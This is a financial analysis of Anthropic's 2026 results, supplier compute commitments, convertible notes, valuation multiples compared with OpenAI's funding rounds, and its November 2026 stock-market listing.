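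Anthropic spent about 72 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing in the first quarter of 2026 and 48 cents in the second. It had committed to much of its capacity in advance, so its costs rose more slowly than its sales. Second-quarter revenue was nearly 15 times that of a year earlier, while computing costs were four times as high. These commitments would hurt Anthropic if sales fell, because it would still have to pay for the capacity.

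### Operating results in 2026

The table shows Anthropic's results for the first three quarters of 2026. The first quarter's operating loss is the half-year result minus the second quarter's profit, and the adjusted dollar amounts are calculated from the published margins.

| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Operating result | −$1,667m | +$974m | −$567m |
| Operating margin | −35% | +8% | −3% |
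| Adjusted operating result | about −$0.6bn | about +$2.2bn | about +$2.5bn |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | +19% | +15% |

Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion over the nine months. Coatue had forecast a far larger loss for the year, even on EBITDA, which normally makes results look better. Anthropic also made its first quarterly operating profit about two years before the break-even date reported in November 2025. The February forecasts were therefore as wrong about losses as about revenue, and in both cases the results were better for the people who bought shares than forecast.

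Operating expenses rose by $6.9 billion between the second and third quarters. Anthropic attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion in short-notice computing costs and $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charges, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue. That is close to its second-quarter margin, but the two are comparable only if the second quarter had no such charges.

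The expensive computing matters more for later years. Anthropic did not disclose the premium it paid for short-notice capacity. If the premium was 50%, the same capacity under long contracts would have cost $3.3 billion, and the saving would have added about ten percentage points to the quarter's operating margin. Anthropic expects to replace these rentals with cheaper long-term capacity as it becomes available, according to Nolan.

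The adjusted figures make Anthropic look somewhat more profitable than it is. They exclude pay in shares, which uses no cash but gives employees part of the company that other shareholders would otherwise own. If Anthropic paid this in cash instead, the figures would include the cost. Excluding donations is easier to justify, since the company could end the matching programme without losing customers. A fair measure of the third quarter would probably exclude donations but count pay in shares as a cost, which gives the 8% margin above, compared with the 24% that Coatue's valuation assumed by 2031.

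### The $80.7 billion net loss

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, about five times its revenue. A change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments accounted for $72.4 billion of the loss, and Parekh attributes another $8.8 billion to a related revaluation of financing agreements. Without those two items, Anthropic would have made a profit of about $0.5 billion.

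A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 through a note that can convert into ten shares. If the share price rises from $10 to $50, the value of the note rises from $100 to $500. A company that carries the note at its current value must then show a debt of $500 and record a loss of $400, even though it has paid out no money. When the investor converts, the company issues ten shares and the debt disappears.

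Amazon holds all of Anthropic's remaining convertible notes, for which it originally lent $6.2 billion, according to Zinner. Anthropic valued the notes at $130.5 billion on 30 September, or about $70.91 for each share they could convert into, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Those figures imply about 1.84 billion shares. At the Series G price of $25.91, adjusted for September's ten-for-one share split, the notes would have been worth about $48 billion. Most of the loss therefore reflects the rise in Anthropic's value since February.

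The size of the loss also depends on an estimate of the notes' value. Amazon valued the same notes on the same day at $146.2 billion, $15.7 billion more than Anthropic did. If Anthropic had used Amazon's figure, its net loss for the nine months would have been about $120 billion instead of $104 billion, with no change in its operations.

Through the notes, Amazon will own far more of Anthropic than $6.2 billion would buy today, and other shareholders will own correspondingly less. But Anthropic agreed to that when it borrowed the money, and an investor who includes the 1.84 billion shares in the total has already accounted for it. Mowshowitz describes the notes as in effect already converted.

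### Long commitments to suppliers

The stronger objection to Anthropic's finances is how much it has committed to spend. In early November 2026, it put its purchase and lease commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. An amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion of that is due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Payments on the rest run to 2045.

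The table lists the largest disclosed arrangements and the money each supplier has put into Anthropic or offered it. Most of the terms come from Zinner. The updated Google commitment comes from Rijo, and the value of the Broadcom leases comes from Parekh.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Terms | Supplier's funding of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3bn to July 2033 | Owed regardless of use | $10bn in March 2026, up to $20bn more |
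| Amazon | At least $110.0bn to April 2036 | Owed regardless of use | $13bn, up to $20bn more |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn to May 2033 | Owed regardless of use | Up to $5bn agreed in November 2025 |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5bn into 2029 | Either side can cancel from early 2027 | |
| Broadcom | About $161bn | Five-year leases of Google's chips | Up to $42bn of credit for the rent |

Anthropic can leave its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches them, while its own customers can mostly stop buying when they like. Those customers had contracted to spend $13.8 billion, less than a fifth of what Anthropic owes suppliers in the year to September 2027 alone.

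Computing took 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter. If the $70.7 billion of commitments for the year to September 2027 were its whole computing bill, Anthropic would need about $147 billion of revenue that year to keep the same ratio. Its run rate in October was $81 billion. The commitments then average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030, which would require about $244 billion of annual revenue at that ratio, compared with the $200 billion for 2031 in Coatue's projection behind the February price. Anthropic could still make a profit with computing above 48% of revenue, but it has committed to computing for a larger business than Series G investors were told to expect.

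Much of Anthropic's computing commitment came after the Series G round. By February the company had publicly committed $30 billion to Microsoft. It signed its financing agreement with Broadcom at the end of March, and the Amazon deal of more than $100 billion dates from April. Series G investors bought shares in a business with smaller obligations, and had to trust its managers not to overcommit later.

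The total overstates what Anthropic could be forced to pay if demand collapsed. Its spending with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, should reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. After fixed periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore cut costs quickly, but SpaceX, which also owns Cursor and builds competing models, could withdraw the capacity when Anthropic needs it most. Tully calculates that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of the $630 billion of contracts detailed in the first filing.

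According to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, Anthropic pays Google, Amazon and Microsoft only as they deliver computing capacity, so a late data centre delays payment. Anthropic's total excludes a further $125 billion to $150 billion that it expects to pay for Google's chips between 2028 and 2031, because the amount depends on how much capacity arrives and how Anthropic uses it.

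### Cash and demand

Anthropic's defenders can point to the $3.9 billion in cash that its operations generated in the first half of 2026, after using $1.5 billion in the same period of 2025. Anthropic spent only $482 million of the $3.9 billion on equipment and other long-lived assets, mainly because its suppliers had bought most of the machines. By the end of September it had $146.6 billion available, including a credit line. Mowshowitz notes that it had raised about $141 billion in its history and still had $131 billion on hand in June.

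That comparison makes Anthropic look thriftier than it was, because $110.8 billion of the money had arrived in the previous six months and the company had barely had time to spend it. The Series G supplied $30 billion of that, and most of the rest came from later investors who paid more per share. February's investors therefore bought before Anthropic had the cash reserve that now protects them.

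Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million new shares in its IPO, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Sets Preliminary $70-to-$78 IPO Range, Targets $1.02 Trillion Valuation* (2026). At the final price of $83, reported in ABC News' *Anthropic announces price of $83 per share for IPO* (2026), they would raise about $66 billion before fees. Basis Desk's *Anthropic Sets $70-$78 IPO Range for $1.4T Nasdaq Debut* (2026) describes a separate $26 billion sale of shares to Nvidia and Google. The two sales would bring Anthropic's total funds to about $239 billion.

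A severe but simple case shows how long that might last. Suppose customers cut their spending by a third from October's level and revenue stays at $54 billion a year. Costs other than computing, pay in shares and donations stay at the second-quarter pace of about $15 billion a year, and Anthropic cancels nothing. It would be short by about $32 billion in the first year:

$54 billion − $70.7 billion − $15 billion = −$31.7 billion

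From October 2027 the shortfall would grow to about $78 billion a year, and the money would run out around the middle of 2030. Without the share sales of November 2026, it would run out in early 2029. Anthropic would therefore have time to cancel what it can and renegotiate the rest, but it could not wait indefinitely for demand to return. Lenders and investors would also be less willing to help a company in that position than they were in 2026.

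Another defense of long computing contracts is that demand has exceeded supply, as Anthropic's costly short-term rentals suggest. While capacity is scarce, long contracts save Anthropic money and keep competitors from taking the machines. If capacity became plentiful, Anthropic would still be paying the old prices while newer competitors rented cheaply and undercut it. Demand in 2026 strongly suggests that Anthropic needed more computers that year, but it is weak evidence of how many the company will need in 2033.

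Anthropic is also trying to narrow the mismatch between its computing costs and its revenue by making the revenue more secure. Kahn reports that it offers business customers cheaper tokens in return for multi-year minimum spending commitments that they cannot cancel. However, each discount reduces the margin available to pay for computing.

### Suppliers who are also investors

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in Anthropic or agreed to, and all gain when it buys more computing. Critics call such deals circular. If a supplier invests $10 billion in a customer that spends $10 billion on the supplier's computers, the supplier records new sales and the customer announces a large investment, but no outside money has come in.

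Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic through convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. In April 2026, Amazon bought another $5.0 billion of shares and offered up to $20 billion more, in a deal that InterCapital links to Anthropic's promise to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud. Zinner reports that $15 billion of the additional money becomes available in $5 billion steps as the two companies reach targets for computing capacity.

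Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, and its total investment could reach $33 billion. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. Even if Amazon invested the full $33 billion and Anthropic spent all of it with Amazon, Anthropic would still need at least $77 billion from customers or other investors to meet that commitment.

The arrangement also adds little to Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic records Amazon's investment as financing and its own payments to Amazon as a cost. Revenue comes in only when someone buys Claude. Amazon, Google and Microsoft buy it for their own use and products, so some revenue comes from companies that also fund Anthropic. Microsoft's GitHub may have been one of Anthropic's two largest customers in 2025. But customers on Amazon's marketplace are usually outside businesses spending their own money, so concern about circular funding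 is no reason to discount those sales.

The objection is stronger against using the investments as evidence of Anthropic's price, because suppliers that invest also profit from what Anthropic buys. Microsoft and Nvidia, which had that second motive, could have supplied up to half of the Series G. The motive has since become less important for Amazon, which valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion in September 2026, more than twice what Anthropic has committed to spend with it over a decade.

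The suppliers' financing is also least dependable when Anthropic's revenue falls short. Google's offer of up to $20 billion depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months, and Google can defer the money if Anthropic misses its targets. Anthropic has met those targets so far. If customers left, it would lose revenue and access to this funding at the same time, while still owing Google the minimum payments.

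Broadcom, which leases Google's chips to Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the interest is added to the debt every quarter, and that the rate is 13% on notes issued while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement. At 9%, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. Anthropic could use the notes to get through a cash shortage, but would need more revenue later to repay them.

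## The valuation multiple and the comparison with OpenAI's 2025 round

Investors usually judge a mature company's price against its profit. Anthropic had no annual profit in February 2026, so they judged its price against its revenue. A revenue multiple is a company's valuation divided by its revenue, so a bakery chain worth $20 million with $10 million in sales has a multiple of 2. The multiple has to account for everything that revenue leaves out, such as growth, costs and risk, so one company can be a bargain at a multiple that would make another overpriced.

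Anthropic's multiple depends heavily on which revenue figure is used. The $380 billion valuation is 83 times the $4.6 billion in revenue that Anthropic recognised in 2025, 27 times its $14 billion run rate, and 21 times the $18 billion that Coatue forecast for 2026. Actual revenue for 2026 will probably be about $54 billion, which would make the multiple about 7.

Revenue for 2025 is the only audited figure of the four, but the company's sales that year averaged about a third of February's pace. Buyers pay for future sales, which a forecast estimates directly, but Coatue's forecast was off by a factor of three. The run rate is a compromise between the two. Private companies announce it more often than any other figure, so most comparisons between them use it.

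### OpenAI's SoftBank-led round

The Stack's *Anthropic raises $30bn at $380bn valuation* ranked Anthropic's Series G as the second-largest private funding round in history, behind the one OpenAI had announced eleven months earlier. OpenAI's *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025), dated 31 March 2025, gives the terms of that earlier round as $40 billion at a post-money valuation of $300 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had raised money the previous October at a valuation of $157 billion, just over half as much.

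The Japanese investment group SoftBank led the round and promised most of the money. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) gives a pre-money valuation of $260 billion and lists two payments, $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion in December. SoftBank planned to have other investors provide $10 billion of the total.

The size of the December payment depended on whether OpenAI recapitalised its "economic waterfall", the rules on who receives the profits of its for-profit subsidiary and in what order. If it failed to do so by the end of 2025, or early 2026 in some circumstances, the payment would shrink to $10 billion. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI could therefore count on $20 billion rather than $40 billion. With only that much new money, the post-money valuation would have been $280 billion.

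OpenAI received the full amount. SoftBank invested $7.5 billion in April and $22.5 billion on 26 December, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). Other investors put in $11.0 billion, which was more than SoftBank had planned for and brought the total to $41.0 billion.

OpenAI's revenue at the time is harder to establish. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Expects Revenue Will Triple to $12.7 Billion This Year* (2025) cites a person familiar with the company's finances for revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 and forecasts of $12.7 billion for 2025 and $29.4 billion for 2026. The Star's *OpenAI's annualized revenue hits $10 billion* (2025) puts the run rate at about $5.5 billion in December 2024 and $10 billion in June 2025. If it grew steadily between those dates, it was about $7.7 billion at the end of March. The June figure excludes licensing revenue,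 according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI says its annualized revenue hits $10 billion* (2025), so the true total was somewhat higher.

OpenAI has also published late-2024 figures of $1 billion in quarterly revenue, or $4 billion a year, and $6 billion in annual recurring revenue, which Sherwood News quotes from a post by OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar. The first figure is based on a full quarter of growing sales, so it should be lower than December's annual pace, and rounding probably explains some of the difference too. Depending on the figure, OpenAI's $300 billion valuation was 50 to 75 times its annual revenue pace at the end of 2024.

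### The two companies on the same measures

The table shows each revenue figure, followed by the valuation as a multiple of that figure. It also includes the round that OpenAI closed on 31 March 2026, seven weeks after the Series G. The year-end and forecast figures for Anthropic predate its round, and the likely total for 2026 assumes that sales stay at October's level.

| | OpenAI, March 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI, March 2026 |
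|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Post-money valuation | $300bn | $380bn | $852bn |
| Revenue in the previous year | $3.7bn (81×) | $4.6bn (83×) | about $13bn (66×) |
| Run rate at the previous year-end | $5.5bn (55×) | about $9bn (42×) | over $20bn (under 43×) |
| Run rate at the round | about $7.7bn (39×) | $14bn (27×) | $24bn (36×) |
| Forecast revenue for the year of the round | $12.7bn (24×) | $18bn (21×) | $29.4bn (29×) |
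| Actual or likely revenue for that year | about $13bn (23×) | about $54bn (7×) | |

Anthropic's valuation was higher than OpenAI's in March 2025, but it was about the same multiple of the previous year's revenue. Anthropic's multiple was slightly lower on forecast revenue and about 30% lower on run-rate revenue. The gap is widest on actual revenue for the year, but that comparison uses TechSpot's figure for OpenAI's 2025 revenue, which no buyer could have known at the time.

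OpenAI made its own forecast, while the $18 billion forecast for Anthropic came from Coatue, an investor. OpenAI's $29.4 billion forecast in the last column was also a year old by March 2026, and the company may have raised it since.

### Whether the comparison is fair

A buyer should pay more for a dollar of revenue when revenue is growing faster, but Anthropic had a lower multiple than OpenAI even though, on growth alone, it should have had a higher one. Anthropic's run rate had grown about elevenfold in the year before the Series G. OpenAI's annual recurring revenue tripled in 2024, from $2 billion to $6 billion, and more than tripled again in 2025.

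The timing of the talks explains much of Anthropic's lower multiple. By 7 January 2026, investors were discussing a deal that would value Anthropic at $360 billion post-money, when its run rate was about $9 billion. That is a multiple of 40, close to OpenAI's 39 in March 2025 and Anthropic's own 37 in September 2025. The run rate then rose by more than half while the price per share stayed the same. Series G investors probably valued a dollar of AI revenue much as other investors had, and got a lower multiple because they bought in February at January's price. OpenAI's round must have involved a similar delay, but it mattered less because OpenAI was growing more slowly.

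The mix of customers could justify a higher multiple for either company. ChatGPT earns small monthly fees from tens of millions of people, none of whom can damage OpenAI by leaving, whereas two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. But a business can increase its spending a hundredfold, which a person with a $20 subscription rarely does. PitchBook scored Anthropic at 8.2 out of 10 for business quality and OpenAI at 4.8, partly on the grounds that consumers stay out of habit and businesses stay under contract. That argument became much weaker in November, when Anthropic's accounts showed only $13.8 billion in contracted future revenue, meaning that its business customers were also staying mainly by choice.

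Anthropic's valuation is a lower multiple of its revenue than OpenAI's, even after adjusting for differences in accounting. If OpenAI's revenue chief is right about how much gross counting adds to Anthropic's revenue, Anthropic's multiple rises to 37, slightly below OpenAI's 39.

SoftBank's staged payment makes OpenAI's multiple look slightly too high. SoftBank paid $22.5 billion of its $30 billion in December 2025, when OpenAI's run rate had passed $20 billion and the agreed price was less than 15 times run rate. But SoftBank had committed to that price in March, whether or not revenue grew, and its main protection covered a failed recapitalisation, not weak sales. A fair adjustment therefore covers only the delay. At 10% a year, holding back $22.5 billion for a little over eight months is worth about $1.6 billion, or 5% of the $30 billion, which lowers the multiple from 39 to about 37.

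The 2025 round's bigger weakness as a yardstick is that one buyer, SoftBank, dominated it. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, has made artificial superintelligence the company's mission, and SoftBank and OpenAI were already partners in Stargate, a project to build data centres for OpenAI. SoftBank also expected to borrow the first $10 billion from Mizuho and other banks. A buyer with strategic reasons and borrowed money may pay more than a pension fund would. Two financial investors led Anthropic's Series G and more than thirty others joined, so its price reflects a wider range of opinion.

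### OpenAI's round of March 2026

OpenAI's next round is closer in time to Anthropic's Series G than its 2025 round, which came eleven months earlier. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) dates SoftBank's part of the deal to 27 February, fifteen days after the Series G, so the two prices come from nearly the same market. OpenAI (2026) announced $122 billion of committed capital at a post-money valuation of $852 billion, and revenue of $2 billion a month. That valuation is about 36 times annualised revenue, compared with 27 times for Anthropic.

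Coatue, D. E. Shaw Ventures, MGX, Dragoneer, Sequoia, Temasek and Fidelity invested in both rounds. They paid a third more per dollar of revenue for OpenAI, although its revenue had grown only about 20% since December and Anthropic's had grown 56% in half that time.

One possible reason for OpenAI's higher multiple is ChatGPT's large number of free users. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers, so about 94% of its users paid no subscription. An advertising test reached an annualized revenue of $100 million in under six weeks. Investors who expected to earn money from those users would accept a higher multiple of current revenue, and Anthropic had no free audience of that size. Expected profitability would instead favor a higher multiple for Anthropic, which reportedly expected to break even in 2028, while OpenAI hoped to become profitable by 2030,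 according to TechSpot.

OpenAI's second price is also a flawed benchmark. Amazon and Nvidia, which supply OpenAI with computing, anchored the round along with SoftBank. SoftBank again paid in stages, with $10 billion on 1 April and the same amount planned for July and October. It borrowed the money for the April payment (SoftBank, *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI*, 2026).

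By the week after OpenAI's round closed, Anthropic's run rate had passed $30 billion. Its February valuation was then less than 13 times run rate, about a third of OpenAI's multiple. Unless investors had strong reasons to expect Anthropic's revenue to fall, either OpenAI was overpriced that spring or Anthropic had been underpriced in February. The comparison doesn't show which, because both prices could be too high.

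### The revenue a buyer needed by 2031

A comparison with OpenAI shows whether Anthropic was expensive for an AI company, but not whether its price was justified, which depends on what it will eventually earn. An investor can work backwards from the price to the revenue that would justify it by assuming the yearly return they want, Anthropic's future after-tax profit margin, and its future price-to-earnings ratio (the multiple of annual profit that the stock market will pay for the company).

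required revenue = $380 billion × (1 + return)⁵ ÷ (profit margin × price-to-earnings ratio)

An investor who wants 15% a year for five years, somewhat more than shares have returned over the long run, needs Anthropic to be worth $764 billion in February 2031. If the company is valued at 25 times that year's profit, it has to earn $30.6 billion. At a profit margin of 20%, that requires $153 billion of revenue.

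The table changes one of these assumptions at a time and keeps the others as they were.

| Assumption changed | Revenue required in 2031 |
|---|---:|
| None (15% return, 20% margin, 25 times profit) | $153bn |
| Return of 10% a year | $122bn |
| Return of 25% a year | $232bn |
| Profit margin of 10% | $306bn |
| Profit margin of 30% | $102bn |
| 15 times profit | $255bn |
| 40 times profit | $96bn |
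| A quarter more shares | $191bn |

The last row allows for dilution. When Anthropic issues shares to employees and new investors, the whole company has to be worth more for each existing share to reach the same price. By the time of its stock-market listing in November 2026, the company had about 23% more shares than the Series G price implies, so the assumed 25% increase over five years is probably low. New shares also bring in cash, which partly offsets the dilution.

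Anthropic's sales had to grow about 56% a year from February's run rate to reach $153 billion in 2031. Coatue's projection of $200 billion was enough in every row except the three with a 25% return, a 10% margin or a ratio of 15. A 10% margin is plausible, since Anthropic's operating margin in the third quarter of 2026 was 8% before tax, excluding donations.

The assumptions are also likely to fail together. If rivals force Anthropic to cut prices, its margin will fall and its growth will slow, and investors pay a lower multiple of profit for a company that grows more slowly. With both a 10% margin and a multiple of 15 times profit, the requirement rises to about $510 billion. A buyer at $380 billion needed Anthropic to grow and to keep some control over its prices.

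In its June 2026 analysis, PitchBook used a different method, discounting future cash flows at 12% a year, and concluded that a $965 billion valuation requires $345 billion to $450 billion in revenue in 2030. At the same ratio, a $380 billion valuation requires $136 billion to $177 billion, a range that includes the $153 billion above.

OpenAI's plans help show how ambitious that figure is. Eight days after the Series G, Ghaffary (2026) reported that OpenAI forecast more than $280 billion in revenue in 2030. Anthropic would need little more than half as much, and not until 2031. But the two companies sell to many of the same customers, and together they would need more than $430 billion a year. OpenAI's forecast reflects the industry's hopes, and it gives Anthropic's investors little comfort if the market turns out to have room for only one company of that size.

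With a 20% profit margin and a price-earnings ratio of 25, Anthropic would be valued at 5 times revenue in 2031, down from 27 times in February 2026. At 5 times revenue, Series G investors would need annual revenue of $76 billion to break even, or $95 billion if the number of shares grew by a quarter. Anthropic's run rate in October 2026 was $81 billion, which already exceeds the first figure but not the second.

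### The May round and the November listing

Anthropic's valuation rose nearly fourfold between February and its listing, but its revenue rose faster, so the multiple kept falling. Each multiple in the table is the valuation divided by the latest run rate at the time.

| | Valuation | Run rate | Multiple |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Series F, September 2025 | $183bn | over $5bn | nearly 37 |
| Series G, February 2026 | $380bn | $14bn | 27 |
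| Series H, May 2026 | $965bn | over $47bn | about 21 |
| Listing price, 18 November 2026 | about $1,500bn | about $81bn | about 19 |
| Closing price, 30 November 2026 | about $1,920bn | about $81bn | about 24 |

Anthropic (2026) announced its Series H on 28 May, three and a half months after the Series G. Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia led the $65 billion round. Cloud companies had already promised $15 billion of that, including $5 billion from Amazon. The chipmakers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, which sell to the companies that build Anthropic's data centres, also invested.

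Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic's confidential S-1 signals summer AI IPO race could heat up fast*, described investors' fear of missing out as strong enough to raise concerns about financial trickery in the private markets. Investors who fear missing out may overpay, which is a reason to trust the May price less. Yet May's investors paid a lower multiple than February's. PitchBook's harshest adjustment excludes the cloud companies' share of sales and everything that Amazon and Google themselves might buy, which leaves $25 billion to $35 billion of revenue and raises the multiple to between 28 and 39. Marketplace fees alone would reduce revenue by an estimated 6% to 10%, so most of the cut depends on PitchBook's guess about purchases by the two investors.

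On 18 November Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the company increased the sale from 825 million shares to 980 million and expected to raise about $79.4 billion, roughly $13 billion more than the original plan would have raised at that price. Seven partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of non-voting stock. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation was below SpaceX's $1.77 trillion at its June listing.

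The share price has swung widely since. On 19 November the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). They finished 17% above the IPO price even though American share indexes hit seven-month lows that day (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The following week the price fell as low as $73.85, below the IPO price. On 30 November it rose about 16% to $106.45, its highest close so far (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026).

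From that low to the 30 November close, Anthropic's market value rose by roughly $590 billion, more than one and a half times the Series G valuation. Anthropic's prospects cannot have changed that much in about a week, so a single day's share price is only a rough guide to what the company is worth.

Investors who bought in February paid $25.91 a share, adjusted for September's share split. On paper, their shares were worth 3.2 times that at the listing price and 4.1 times at the 30 November close. An investor who wanted 15% a year needed the price to double by 2031, and it had more than tripled in nine months.

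### Sceptics, supporters and hindsight

Most of Anthropic's public supporters in February had just invested in it. Philippe Laffont of Coatue credited the company's focus on coding agents and business customers for its rapid adoption, and GIC's Choo Yong Cheen called it "the clear category leader in enterprise AI" in Anthropic's announcement. Coatue and GIC also helped lead the May round, at two and a half times the February valuation, which is stronger evidence of their confidence than this praise. They put in new money after seeing another quarter's results, though as existing shareholders they also gained from the higher price.

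Sceptics were most vocal at the listing. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer of the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, called the opening valuation "too rich for our tastes" in Krudy (2026), *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*. He cited uncertainty about the size of the market and about moats, the advantages that stop competitors from taking a company's customers. The billionaire investor Ken Fisher advised waiting, since buyers can often get a better price long after a company lists. His advice was about listings in general, and it held here for buyers who acted quickly, because the shares fell to $73.85 a week later.

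Hobbs's doubts apply to the February price too, but much less strongly. On the same assumptions, Series G buyers need Anthropic to have $153 billion of revenue after five years, while buyers at the listing price need about $603 billion. Someone could reasonably think that Anthropic will reach the lower figure and miss the higher one. In PitchBook's pessimistic case, however, even February's buyers would lose money. Revenue reaches $150 billion to $200 billion in 2030, on the scale that Coatue projected, but thin margins leave Anthropic worth $180 billion to $290 billion, well below $380 billion.

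The later rise in Anthropic's valuation is evidence that the February price was reasonable, but weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose one investor in February saw a 30% chance that Anthropic would be worth $1,500 billion by the end of the year and a 70% chance that it would be worth $100 billion. The average outcome is then $520 billion, which makes $380 billion a good price. A second investor gave the same two outcomes chances of 10% and 90%, so the average was $240 billion and $380 billion was far too much. The $1,500 billion valuation that followed was three times as likely on the first investor's view, so it supports that view, but it could also have happened if the second investor was right and February's buyers were lucky.

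The forecasts from that winter suggest that luck played a large part. By early April, Anthropic had already passed the $30 billion run rate forecast for the end of the year. Investors who paid 27 times revenue got this unexpected growth without paying extra for it. If Anthropic had only met the forecast and investors had valued it at 19 times run rate, as they did in November, it would have been worth about $560 billion at the end of the year, still a gain of nearly half before dilution.

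The share price also partly reflects the same judgement as in February. Investors who paid $83, like those in Series G, were relying on profits that Anthropic has yet to earn. If they are too optimistic, the higher price is not evidence that the February valuation was right. The extra revenue is firmer evidence because customers have already paid it, but investors at both $25.91 and $83 still don't know how much of it Anthropic can keep as profit.
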